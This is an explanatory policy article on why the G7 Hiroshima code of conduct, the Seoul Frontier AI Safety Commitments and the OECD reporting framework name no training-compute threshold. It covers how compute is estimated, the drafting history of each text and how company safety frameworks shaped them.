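# Why the G7, OECD and Seoul frontier AI commitments contain no numerical compute thresholds

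## What is a compute threshold, and what are these three instruments?

A compute threshold is the amount of training calculation above which a rule applies to an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Lawmakers use thresholds to pick out the most advanced models. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25 arithmetic operations. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had one at 10^26.

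While those rules were taking shape, governments and companies agreed on three voluntary international texts about advanced AI: the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct (October 2023), the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies accepted at a summit in Seoul (May 2024), and a reporting framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, or OECD (February 2025). None contains a compute figure. That needs some explaining, because the texts concern many of the same developers as the laws and overlap with the laws in substance, above all in calling for developers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

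### Counting training compute

A compute threshold refers to a model's training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication in the number format that AI chips mostly work with. People often confuse training compute with a chip's speed, which engineers quote in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. After a week at that speed, it has performed about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

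The annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models describes two common ways to estimate the total. In the hardware-based method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, an image generator took 200,000 hours of A100 time. At a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

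The other method needs no information about chips. For a large language model of the standard design,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It first runs the token through the model to get a prediction, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of text the model handles at once, but in a large model that work is usually a small part of the total.

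It also assumes a "dense" model, which uses every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which activate only some of their parameters for each token. For these, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows the convention of counting only the active parameters. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore have a very large total parameter count and still fall under a compute threshold.

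Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient worked example because the company published both inputs. According to Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta's figure for Llama is the same. To reach it in a week, a developer would need about 200,000 A100 chips running at full theoretical speed. The total is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the US one. The Commission tolerates an error of 30% in such estimates, which would not be enough to move Llama across either threshold. To agree on a common threshold, the EU and the US would therefore have had to decide whether it should cover models like Llama.

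There is less agreement on which computation to count than on how to calculate the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of text. Their reason is partly practical. Fine-tuning, the later and shorter training that adapts a model to its uses, typically added about 1% to the total, and developers repeat it many times. When the Commission applies the 10^25 figure, it also counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards. It excludes safety evaluations and failed experiments.

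Heim and Koessler did not think the exact method of measurement was critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a model far from the threshold, but for one close to it, the method could determine which side it falls on. The 1% figure describes models up to 2024, so it is a poor guide to any developer that has since moved a larger share of its compute to the later stages of training.

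### Which kind of threshold, and for what purpose

A threshold can measure capability or risk instead of compute. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, shown by testing, at which a developer must add safeguards. One example is the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on harm, stated as a probability and a severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests a form this limit could take: the chance that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

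Capability is closer than compute to what people worry about, and risk is closer still, but each is harder to measure than the one before. A developer can read training compute off its engineering records. To establish a capability it needs good tests, and to estimate a risk it needs to know something about criminals, victims and defences as well as the model. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but dependable methods for estimating the risks are lacking, as *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports from its consultation of experts. The survey also warns that some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean an ability together with the safeguards that would make it acceptable, while others mean the ability alone.

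A threshold can work as a scope rule or an action threshold. A scope rule determines which models or developers a text covers. An action threshold determines when a covered developer has to do something, such as add safeguards, delay a release or stop. Heim and Koessler cite an example of a scope rule from EU law on online platforms, under which a platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks it poses. Regulators and companies use that number to identify which platforms to examine, not to mark the point where a platform becomes dangerous.

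Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model yet to test. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Compute is also closely related to cost. On Heim and Koessler's optimistic assumptions about rental prices in 2024, the chips for a 10^25 run cost about $7 million and those for a 10^26 run about $70 million, so a threshold in that range doesn't affect university groups or most small firms.

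Training compute works poorly as an action threshold. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations in which more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Each correlation is imprecise, and the imprecision accumulates along the chain. Estimates they cite suggest that improvements after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while barely changing the compute total.

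A further difficulty is that training compute is fixed once training ends. A developer that finds its model too helpful to weapon-makers can restrict access or filter the answers, which may lower the risk, but no safeguard can reduce the number of operations already performed. A developer can therefore work with a rule such as "keep the risk below this level or do not release", but replacing the risk level with a FLOP figure would ban the release of any model trained with more compute than that.

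Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute as an "initial filter" and then use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. The exception is precautions such as strong security during a very large training run, which developers could drop if they later prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler discuss a 2024 paper by the researcher Sara Hooker, who objects even to the filter because she doubts that compute tracks risk well enough and expects any fixed figure to go out of date quickly. They accept much of her first point but answer that a filter can be crude as long as crossing the threshold has only minor consequences.

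If this is right, it is unsurprising that an international text would leave compute out of its action thresholds. The absence of compute from the scope rules is harder to explain, because it would have been useful there.

### The three instruments

The G7 is a group of seven large advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the EU takes part in its meetings. On 30 October 2023, during Japan's presidency, G7 leaders welcomed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima code). The code offers "voluntary guidance" in the form of eleven actions, from testing models before release to protecting personal data. It is meant for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", whether they are companies, universities or public bodies. The leaders called on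 these organisations to commit to the code and left each government free to implement the actions in its own way.

The OECD reporting framework grew out of the code. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental body, to find a way to monitor whether organisations were applying the code. The result is a voluntary questionnaire built around the code's eleven actions. When the OECD (2025) launched it in February 2025, thirteen companies had already pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first round produced 25 reports. The OECD (2026) released a simpler second version on 28 May 2026, with separate treatment for organisations that build models, build applications or only deploy them. More than 50 organisations have now pledged to use it, including some that are not frontier AI developers, such as a Paris transport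 operator and a preparatory school.

Companies made the Seoul commitments at a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen developers voluntarily agreed to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on severe risks that includes the thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable. They agreed to do this by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The sixteen included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, so the commitments extended beyond the G7 countries. More companies had joined by February 2025.

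The commitments are easy to confuse with the similarly named Seoul Ministerial Statement, which came out of the same summit. In that statement, dated 22 May 2024, 27 states and the EU planned to work towards their own thresholds for severe risk. The commitments were finished a day earlier and apply to companies rather than governments. Neither text is clearly binding.

### The evidence on motive

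No one who drafted these texts has published a drafting record that explains why a compute figure was left out. The closest source is the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), which recounts how the G7 came to ask the OECD for a monitoring mechanism. It helps explain where the questionnaire came from but not why the number is missing, so any explanation of the omission has to be inferred from other material.

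The texts are the most reliable part of that material because they show what the drafters chose to write instead of a compute figure. They don't record whether anyone proposed a figure and had it rejected, or whether the subject never came up.

President Biden signed the US order, with its threshold of 10^26, on the same day the G7 leaders welcomed the Hiroshima code. At least one member government therefore had a number ready that it considered good enough for its own use. Unfamiliarity with compute thresholds cannot explain their absence from the code for the G7 as a whole, though the shared date does not show what American officials said to the other six governments.

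Official statements offer little explanation for the absence of compute thresholds. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the G7 leaders promised to keep reviewing the code so that it stayed "responsive to this rapidly evolving technology". A fixed figure would fit poorly with that aim, but the leaders did not say so. The UK government's press release announcing the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, quotes 25 ministers, executives and researchers, none of whom mentions training compute. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto praised the commitments' flexibility, and Anna Makanju of OpenAI praised their emphasis on refining methods as the science develops.

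The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which closed the summit, comes a little closer to an explanation. It describes the states' planned thresholds in terms of what models can do, which suggests officials in Seoul were thinking about capabilities. This indicates a preference, but the document gives no reason for rejecting compute thresholds.

Later opinion is more plentiful but needs the most care. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in September and October 2024. The experts disagreed about what role compute thresholds should play, but widely agreed that compute alone should not be used to decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. Three of the six authors worked at the OECD, and most of the people they invited belonged to the OECD's network of experts. The survey is therefore better evidence about the setting of the OECD questionnaire than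 about the other two texts. When the survey began, the Hiroshima code was almost a year old and the Seoul commitments were about four months old.

Much the same is true of *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) by Cohere, a Canadian developer that signed the Seoul commitments in May. The paper, published in July, disputes that more training compute necessarily means more risk. It is good evidence of what one signatory believed that summer. There is no record of whether Cohere had pressed the point before signing, or needed to.

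## Why does the G7 code of conduct name no figure?

The Hiroshima code has several places where a compute figure would have fitted, and in each of them the drafters used an adjective.

### The wording of the code

The G7 addressed the code, in its first sentence, to organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced generative systems and foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses). The code does not define how advanced a system must be to qualify. The phrase is also relative, so a model that was among the most advanced in October 2023 could fall outside the code's scope a year later, without changing, because rivals had overtaken it. By contrast, a model that exceeds a fixed compute threshold will always exceed it, and more models do so every year.

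Later parts of the code also use adjectives instead of figures. Action 3 calls for transparency reports on "all new significant releases" without defining "significant". Action 1 calls for testing at "several checkpoints", particularly before release. The code could have tied these checkpoints to compute, for instance by recommending a test each time training compute doubled, but it leaves the timing to the developer. The closest it comes to a threshold for action is a sentence saying that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights, but it doesn't specify how probable or severe those risks must be.

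Action 1 also lists the risks that developers should consider in their tests:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including help that makes them easier for non-state groups to obtain;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- dangers to health and safety, including from systems that control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure;
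- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harm to individuals and communities, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation;
- a chain reaction in which one event harms a whole city, community or field of activity.

All seven concern what a system can do or what might follow from its use, and none depends on the size of the model. Only the last gives any indication of scale, and it describes how far the harm might extend.

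The drafters adjusted the burden in another way, by asking organisations to act "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". A developer of a modest model can therefore do less than a developer of a powerful one. But a developer has to assess the risk before it knows how thorough the assessment should be. Heim and Koessler's "initial filter" would have helped here, because a developer knows its training compute before it has tested anything.

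Two other passages could each explain why the code names no figure, though both were written before it. One describes the list of actions as a "living document" that will be reviewed and updated. The other allows jurisdictions to take "their own unique approaches" to implementing the actions.

### Drafting, May to October 2023

The process began at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, where, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI. The OECD compiled a report on risks and opportunities for the group in July and August. On 7 September the digital ministers met online and endorsed a statement, G7 (2023), with ten possible principles for developers. The statement outlines most of the eventual code and contains no compute figure. It also includes the phrase "living document" and an earlier version of the sentence about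 jurisdictions, which mentions legal frameworks, voluntary commitments and combinations of the two.

The ministers had also promised to keep considering intellectual property and data protection. By early October the draft had an eleventh guideline on those subjects, according to *G-7 plans to ask AI companies to agree to watermarks, audits* (Deutsch and Nardelli, 2023), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the text. The G7 released draft guiding principles on 13 October. The European Commission surveyed the public on them until 20 October, and G7 members were to compile the code afterwards, according to the law firm Covington (2023). In *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*, the European Commission confirmed that the principles took account of the survey and then formed the basis of the code. The leaders issued both documents on 30 October, ten days after the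 survey closed, which left little time to negotiate a number if nobody had raised one before.

The wording of the scope changed during these weeks. In September the ministers wrote of "advanced AI systems, such as foundation models and generative AI", while the October text covers only "the most advanced" of them. The comparison is loose because the September statement described a plan and was not a draft of the code, but it suggests that someone thought the scope too wide and narrowed it with a superlative.

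The available accounts of the drafting don't mention anyone proposing or rejecting a compute figure. Deutsch and Nardelli had a copy of the draft and sources who knew about the private negotiations. Those sources described a dispute over monitoring, in which the EU wanted a mechanism to check whether companies complied and publicly name those that did not, while the United States opposed any oversight. If there had been a serious argument over compute, the reporters might have heard about it too, though a brief exchange between officials could easily have gone unreported. A figure was most likely never a major issue in the talks.

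### What the drafters took from the White House

The United States brought its own text to the negotiation. In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, July 2023), the Biden administration set out voluntary commitments by several AI companies and promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct. Deutsch and Nardelli reported that American officials were pressing the other G7 countries to adopt those commitments. Inflection AI, a US developer that had signed them, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on the July text and extended it beyond the United States.

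The wording of the two documents supports this. The July text has five headings for testing: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; system interaction and tool use; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. All five reappear in Action 1, in places word for word. For example, both texts include the same qualification that cyber capabilities may have useful defensive applications. The G7 code adds nuclear risks, critical infrastructure, models that train other models, democratic values and the chain-reaction risk. Much of its language on insider threats and on labelling AI-generated content also comes from the July text.

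The G7 code does not include the scope rule from the July White House commitments. Where those commitments mention particular models, they cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. It has no unit for "overall more powerful", but a developer could compare its new model with existing products. On a strict reading, the named models were outside the scope and only their successors were covered. The code names no reference models and does not exempt models already released.

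Inheritance therefore explains the risk list much better than the scope. The G7 drafters had a fairly definite scope rule in front of them and replaced it with a vaguer one. Two plausible reasons are that all five reference models came from American companies, which would have looked odd in a text for seven countries and the EU, and that the list would have needed updating within months. No official has given either reason. The drafters also added to the American text where they wanted something more. But the July commitments, the most influential text in the negotiation, had no compute figure, so a government that wanted one would have had to introduce it.

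### Two American texts, one with a number

President Biden's executive order, which included the figure of 10^26, came out on the same day as the code. VentureBeat covered the two together that day, and Inflection AI welcomed both in a single post. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) dates the G7 statement to 30 October in Japanese time, which ended at 11 a.m. in Washington. American officials must have been finishing both documents in the same weeks.

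The same administration thus wrote scope rules for advanced models twice in about three months. It named existing products when it asked companies for promises and used a number when it imposed a legal duty to report. This is the best evidence for the view that a voluntary code did not need a figure. A company that misjudges whether a voluntary code applies to it breaks no law. Under a legal duty, however, companies have to know whether they are covered, and officials have to be able to prove that a company is covered to enforce the duty.

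The dispute over monitoring also suggests why the code names no figure. The EU sought but did not win a mechanism for naming companies that fell short. Such a mechanism would have required someone to decide which companies the code covered, and "the most advanced AI systems" would have been a poor basis for accusing one. In the final text, the governments committed only to develop proposals for monitoring later, so no one was checking compliance in October 2023 and there was little need for a precise boundary.

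Still, a voluntary text can contain numbers, and at least one July signatory wanted thresholds in one. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), an October paper on the EU negotiations, Google argued that codes of conduct were the most suitable place to define and update "methodology, thresholds and technical details". It had thresholds based on performance tests in mind and objected to using compute. Two models trained with the same number of operations, it said, would differ in safety if only one had careful data checks and continuous safety testing. Google accepted that larger models tended to be more capable, but only while the design, training algorithm and data stayed the same, and in practice all three kept changing.

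The paper was written to lobby EU legislators, and nothing connects it to the G7 talks. But it shows that a code without a compute figure suited at least one company whose support the G7 wanted. Google had still proposed some kind of threshold for Europe, whereas the G7 code has none.

### Where the EU's own figure stood on 30 October

The EU helped draft the code while negotiating its AI Act in "trilogues", meetings between the European Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states) and the Commission. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* recounts that the Parliament's June 2023 position put obligations on foundation models regardless of their risk category. The idea of a separate tier for the most powerful models entered the trilogues only in October.

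At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, the Commission suggested heavier duties for models with a significant impact. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) cites a press report in which an unnamed source said the threshold was "not yet clear" but "size could be a criterion". A note of 17 October from the Spanish Council presidency set out possible compromises on foundation models but still contained no draft legal text (Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023)).

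By the trilogue of 24 October, the presidency had proposed defining "very capable foundation models" by computing power, according to *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement by the industry association European AI Forum, the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies. They rejected the plan, arguing that a specific metric would need constant updating and would be easy to evade. They also denied any correlation between compute and capability, which goes further than Google's paper and is hard to reconcile with the record of larger models outperforming smaller ones. The statement also makes the common mistake of treating FLOPS as operations per second, which shows that even organisations close to the negotiation did not yet fully understand the unit.

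Negotiators at that trilogue had reportedly agreed on tiers, with stricter duties for "high-impact" models. But the law firm Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) noted two days after the trilogue began that the criteria for high impact still needed defining. So four days before the G7 published its code, the EU had a candidate unit but hadn't yet agreed on a number.

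The presidency's next major draft, a note dated 28 November with the same title as October's (Council of the European Union, 2023), introduced a compute threshold. A model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the US order. A separate test of reach set a threshold of 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The draft also gave the Commission power to update both thresholds. By 7 December, negotiators had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), which cited a compromise document seen by the news outlet Euractiv.

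Given this sequence, a persuasive explanation for the code naming no figure is that members' laws were still unsettled. A shared figure in October would almost certainly have been the American one, because no other member had one to offer. If the EU had accepted it, European officials would have endorsed 10^26 in the G7 and then settled on 10^25 at home within six weeks. A voluntary code would not have bound the trilogue, but opponents of the lower figure could have cited it.

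Some of the EU's largest members had doubts about the tier itself. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023) reported on 1 December that France, Germany and Italy, all G7 members, preferred "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements. However, this was a month after the code, and agreement on tiers had still looked likely after the October trilogue, so the report cannot establish what the three governments wanted while the code was being drafted.

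Approaches differed more widely outside Europe. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) compared the members' rules in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. They found that Canada, like the EU, was working on a law that would apply across industries, while Japan, Britain and the United States leaned towards rules for particular sectors or for powerful foundation models. Canada's 2022 bill focused on high-impact uses of AI. A government that regulates uses has less need for a training compute figure than one that regulates models.

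The sentence on "unique approaches" allows for these differences, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because it concerns how governments implement the actions. Seven governments could have shared a scope figure and still implemented the code in seven ways. Stronger evidence is that the G7 asked organisations to follow the code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". In Kyoto that October, Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, likewise described the code as a bridge until regulation was in place, Reuters reported (Foo, 2023). The drafters expected each government to add the detail later and separately, and a compute threshold is the sort of detail they could leave to that stage.

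### The promise to revise

The remaining explanation is that the drafters expected to revise the code often and did not want a number that would become outdated. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, two legal scholars writing a year later, take a view close to this. They observe that the G7 framework "avoids a rigid definition" of advanced AI, and think this likely reflects a wish to adapt as the technology changes. This is an informed guess, and it concerns the definition in general rather than compute.

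The timing gives this explanation only modest support. The ministers had already used the phrase "living document" on 7 September, almost four weeks before the first report that the EU might use model size as a criterion. They can't have coined it in response to that debate, although they may have found it convenient later. A promise of revision can also be an argument for including a number, since a figure that will become outdated is safer in a text under regular review than in one that no one intends to reopen. The EU's November draft included both a threshold and a power to change it.

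The G7 had no equivalent of that power. The Commission could have updated the EU's threshold through secondary legislation, whereas changing the code would need fresh agreement among seven governments and the EU, under a presidency that passes to another country every year. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), has a timeline running to March 2026 that lists new groups of supporting countries and organisations and the OECD's questionnaire, but no revised code. A figure written into the code in October 2023 would probably still be there. If the drafters foresaw this, they had a good reason to leave a figure out, but they publicly promised to keep the text up to date.

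The best explanation for the omission is that the code was voluntary, so it could work without a figure, and that the laws were unsettled, so any figure would have been awkward to agree on. The July commitments shaped the draft but did not dictate its scope, and the prospect of revision was at most another reason for caution.

### Who decides which developers are covered?

The drawback of the vague wording is that developers judge for themselves whether the code applies to them. Cleary Gottlieb's *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct*, a client memorandum issued soon after the code, on 1 November 2023, pointed out that it "does not define conclusively" an advanced AI system. *The Illusion of International Consensus* (Schildkraut and Millar, 2024) described the whole code as fairly high-level principles, not concrete requirements.

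A developer whose best model is a year behind the leaders can endorse the code and get credit for it, or not endorse it and say that its systems are not among the most advanced. Both positions are consistent with the text, and the code gives no body the job of deciding whether such a developer's systems count as most advanced. A figure would have let outsiders list the developers above it and see which had not endorsed the code, although taking part would still have been voluntary.

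Meta's Llama 3.1 falls between the EU threshold of 10^25 and the US threshold of 10^26. By CAIDP's list, Meta is not among the 17 organisations that published the first reports on how they apply the code, in April 2025. If the code had set a threshold of 10^25, a critic could have said that Meta had a model within its scope and had not reported on it. Because the code has no threshold, the critic first has to argue that Llama 3.1 was still one of the most advanced systems by then. A threshold of 10^26 would have left the model outside the code, so the benefit of a threshold would have depended heavily on which figure the G7 picked.

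Defenders of the loose wording can point to how many governments and organisations have signed up. By March 2026 the group of governments supporting the Hiroshima process had 66 countries and regions, and a parallel group for organisations had 38 members. The first 17 reports included ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and from the telecoms companies NTT, KDDI and TELUS. If the code had set a high compute threshold, many such organisations would have concluded that it was not meant for them, even though some of its actions, such as protecting personal data and labelling AI-generated content, are worth following at any scale.

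That is a fair defence of a code for the whole industry, but a less convincing one for a code addressed to developers of the most advanced systems. A threshold would not have excluded supporting governments, which don't train models, and smaller organisations below it could still have volunteered. The code was widely endorsed with a vague scope, but we can't tell from the numbers whether the vagueness was the cause. CAIDP belongs to the organisations' group and calls the process "critical progress". Yet in June 2025 it urged the G7 leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law, arguing that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights.

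## Why did the Seoul commitments leave thresholds to the companies?

The Hiroshima code contained nothing that a developer could use as a threshold. Less than seven months later, on 21 May 2024, sixteen developers accepted the Seoul commitments, which centre on thresholds but contain no figures, for compute or anything else. Each company agreed to set its own limit on acceptable risk and publish it.

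### What the companies promised

The Seoul commitments have eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four form a procedure. Under paragraph I, a company assesses the risks of its models throughout their life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the models can do, the setting in which people will use them and how well the safeguards work. It should also draw on tests by outsiders, such as independent evaluators or the company's home government.

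Under paragraph II, the company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It checks whether a model has crossed them and monitors how close the model is to doing so. It should explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations it would consider intolerable.

Under Paragraph III, the company says how its safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing how the model behaves or by protecting unreleased weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run). Paragraph IV covers models that reach a threshold anyway. The company may continue only if it judges that the residual risk (what remains after safeguards) would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, it has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

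Suppose a company decides that its models must never give a novice substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen, and tests show that a new model does. The company filters the model's answers, restricts access and tests again. If the remaining risk is low enough, it can release the model. Otherwise it has to find better safeguards or abandon the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such promises "if-then commitments" and describes them as a key part of companies' current safety frameworks.

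A note at the end of the commitments lists what companies can base thresholds on: "model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts", or "other relevant risk factors". The list does not name compute, but the last item could include it. The industry seems to have read the note that way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from a body that leading developers set up, refers readers to paragraph II of the commitments for ways to define thresholds and lists compute first among the main approaches. It says compute is "at best" an initial filter, because some small models may be dangerous and some large ones harmless.

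The note also says that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. A compute threshold would be easier to assess than anything the note lists, because experts could disagree about, for instance, what counts as "substantial help". But paragraphs III and IV only work if safeguards can bring a model back below the threshold, and safeguards cannot change how much compute was used to train it. That is enough to explain why the drafters did not use a FLOP figure as an action threshold.

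### Who and what the text covers

A figure would have been more useful in the scope rule, where the drafters had two substitutes for it.

The Seoul commitments name the developers they cover. For a voluntary text, this is better than a numerical threshold because it requires no calculation and leaves no dispute about who is covered. It also makes failures easy to count. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the list had grown to twenty companies, and eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a safety framework. Nobody could make the same count for the Hiroshima code, which doesn't specify which developers it is for. A list omits any developer that declines to sign, but a compute threshold in a voluntary text would not have bound that developer either.

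The commitments cover only a company's frontier AI, which the drafters defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The British government had used almost the same definition for its first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but with "today's most advanced models". Koessler and colleagues noticed the missing "today's" and took it to mean that the frontier moves as models improve. The UK government's February 2024 consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, still had the older wording, so the change probably came in the three months before Seoul.

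Without the word "today's", the standard rises with the leading models, as it does in the Hiroshima code. The earlier wording set a fixed standard if "today's" referred to the models of late 2023.

Read strictly, the definition of frontier AI also excludes models that come close to the leading ones without matching them. A signatory whose models were a generation behind would still have to publish a framework, because that promise applies to the company, but it could argue that the framework covered none of its current models. A compute figure would have settled the question for each model. The drafters therefore established which companies were covered but left open which models were, much as the G7 had done.

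### Where the procedure came from

The four-step procedure was about eight months old when the companies accepted it in Seoul. Anthropic had published a similar one on 19 September 2023. According to *Scaling AI Safely*, an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, the testing organisation ARC Evals (now METR) helped write Anthropic's procedure.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sorts models into "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Each higher level requires stronger precautions, and Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay release if it could not meet them. The policy defines "scaling" as making systems more capable, whether through more training compute or better algorithms. Under that definition, a model could move up a level through better algorithms alone, so a compute figure could not have marked the levels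 reliably. Anthropic also declined to define all the higher levels at once, because nobody had yet built the systems they would describe.

The British government took up the idea within weeks. Before the Bletchley summit it asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. They did so on 27 October 2023, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On the same day it released a guide to what such policies might contain, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The guide opens with "responsible capability scaling", and its practices match the Seoul paragraphs closely:

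| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | British guide, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| I. Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Assess risks before developing and deploying a model, then keep monitoring |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Specify risk thresholds in advance and link them to dangerous capabilities |
| III. Say how safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds | Commit to particular safeguards at each threshold, then reassess the remaining risk |
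| IV. Continue only if residual risk stays below the thresholds; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy | Prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold without the agreed safeguards |

The guide also comes close to explaining the choice of measure when it states that policies for frontier AI must be proportionate and based on capabilities, "which are the key driver of risk". No other official statement before Seoul explains as directly why a host government would think in terms of capability. But this is not an argument against using compute, which officials could have regarded as a rough indicator of capability. They also presented the guide as a set of ideas that companies could choose from and said that it was not government policy.

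Anthropic welcomed the guide's approach and said in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the government, that it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies. On 18 December 2023, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which FAS found structurally similar to the ARC Evals model. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Three of the sixteen signatories then had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and all three used capability thresholds.

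The UK government had announced in its February response that it would spend 2024 encouraging companies to develop "responsible capability scaling policies". The Seoul commitments carried out that plan. Three of the sixteen signatories already had such a policy, and the other thirteen agreed to write one. In the government's press release, OpenAI's Anna Makanju named the company's Preparedness Framework as an example of the practices that the commitments would spread.

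These precedents are the best-documented reason for the form of the Seoul thresholds. The leading companies already had thresholds, the host government had endorsed the approach in writing, and neither would have gained much by switching to a different unit. But the precedents don't fully explain the absence of compute, because at least one of the company policies used it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary written when OpenAI's framework came out, reports that the company planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubled. OpenAI still based its decisions about when to act on capability.

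The Seoul drafters could have adopted that rule without agreeing on a total amount of compute, because a doubling is a ratio. They wrote only that companies should assess risk during training "as appropriate". They may have left the rule out because it would have required every developer to adjust for algorithmic improvements in the same way and no common method existed, or because nobody suggested it.

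### What the British government thought of compute

The British hosts were open to compute thresholds. In their February 2024 response, they proposed that any future law use "dynamic thresholds" to identify the few developers of the most powerful systems. According to their preliminary analysis, the initial thresholds could combine training compute with tests of capability in risky areas. The government said these two proxies together could predict capabilities "reasonably well", at least for the time being.

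The government had not made up its mind, though. The response ends its discussion of the subject with questions for experts, including "Is compute a useful proxy for now, if thresholds remain dynamic?" The wording suggests that officials leaned towards yes, provided the threshold could be regularly updated.

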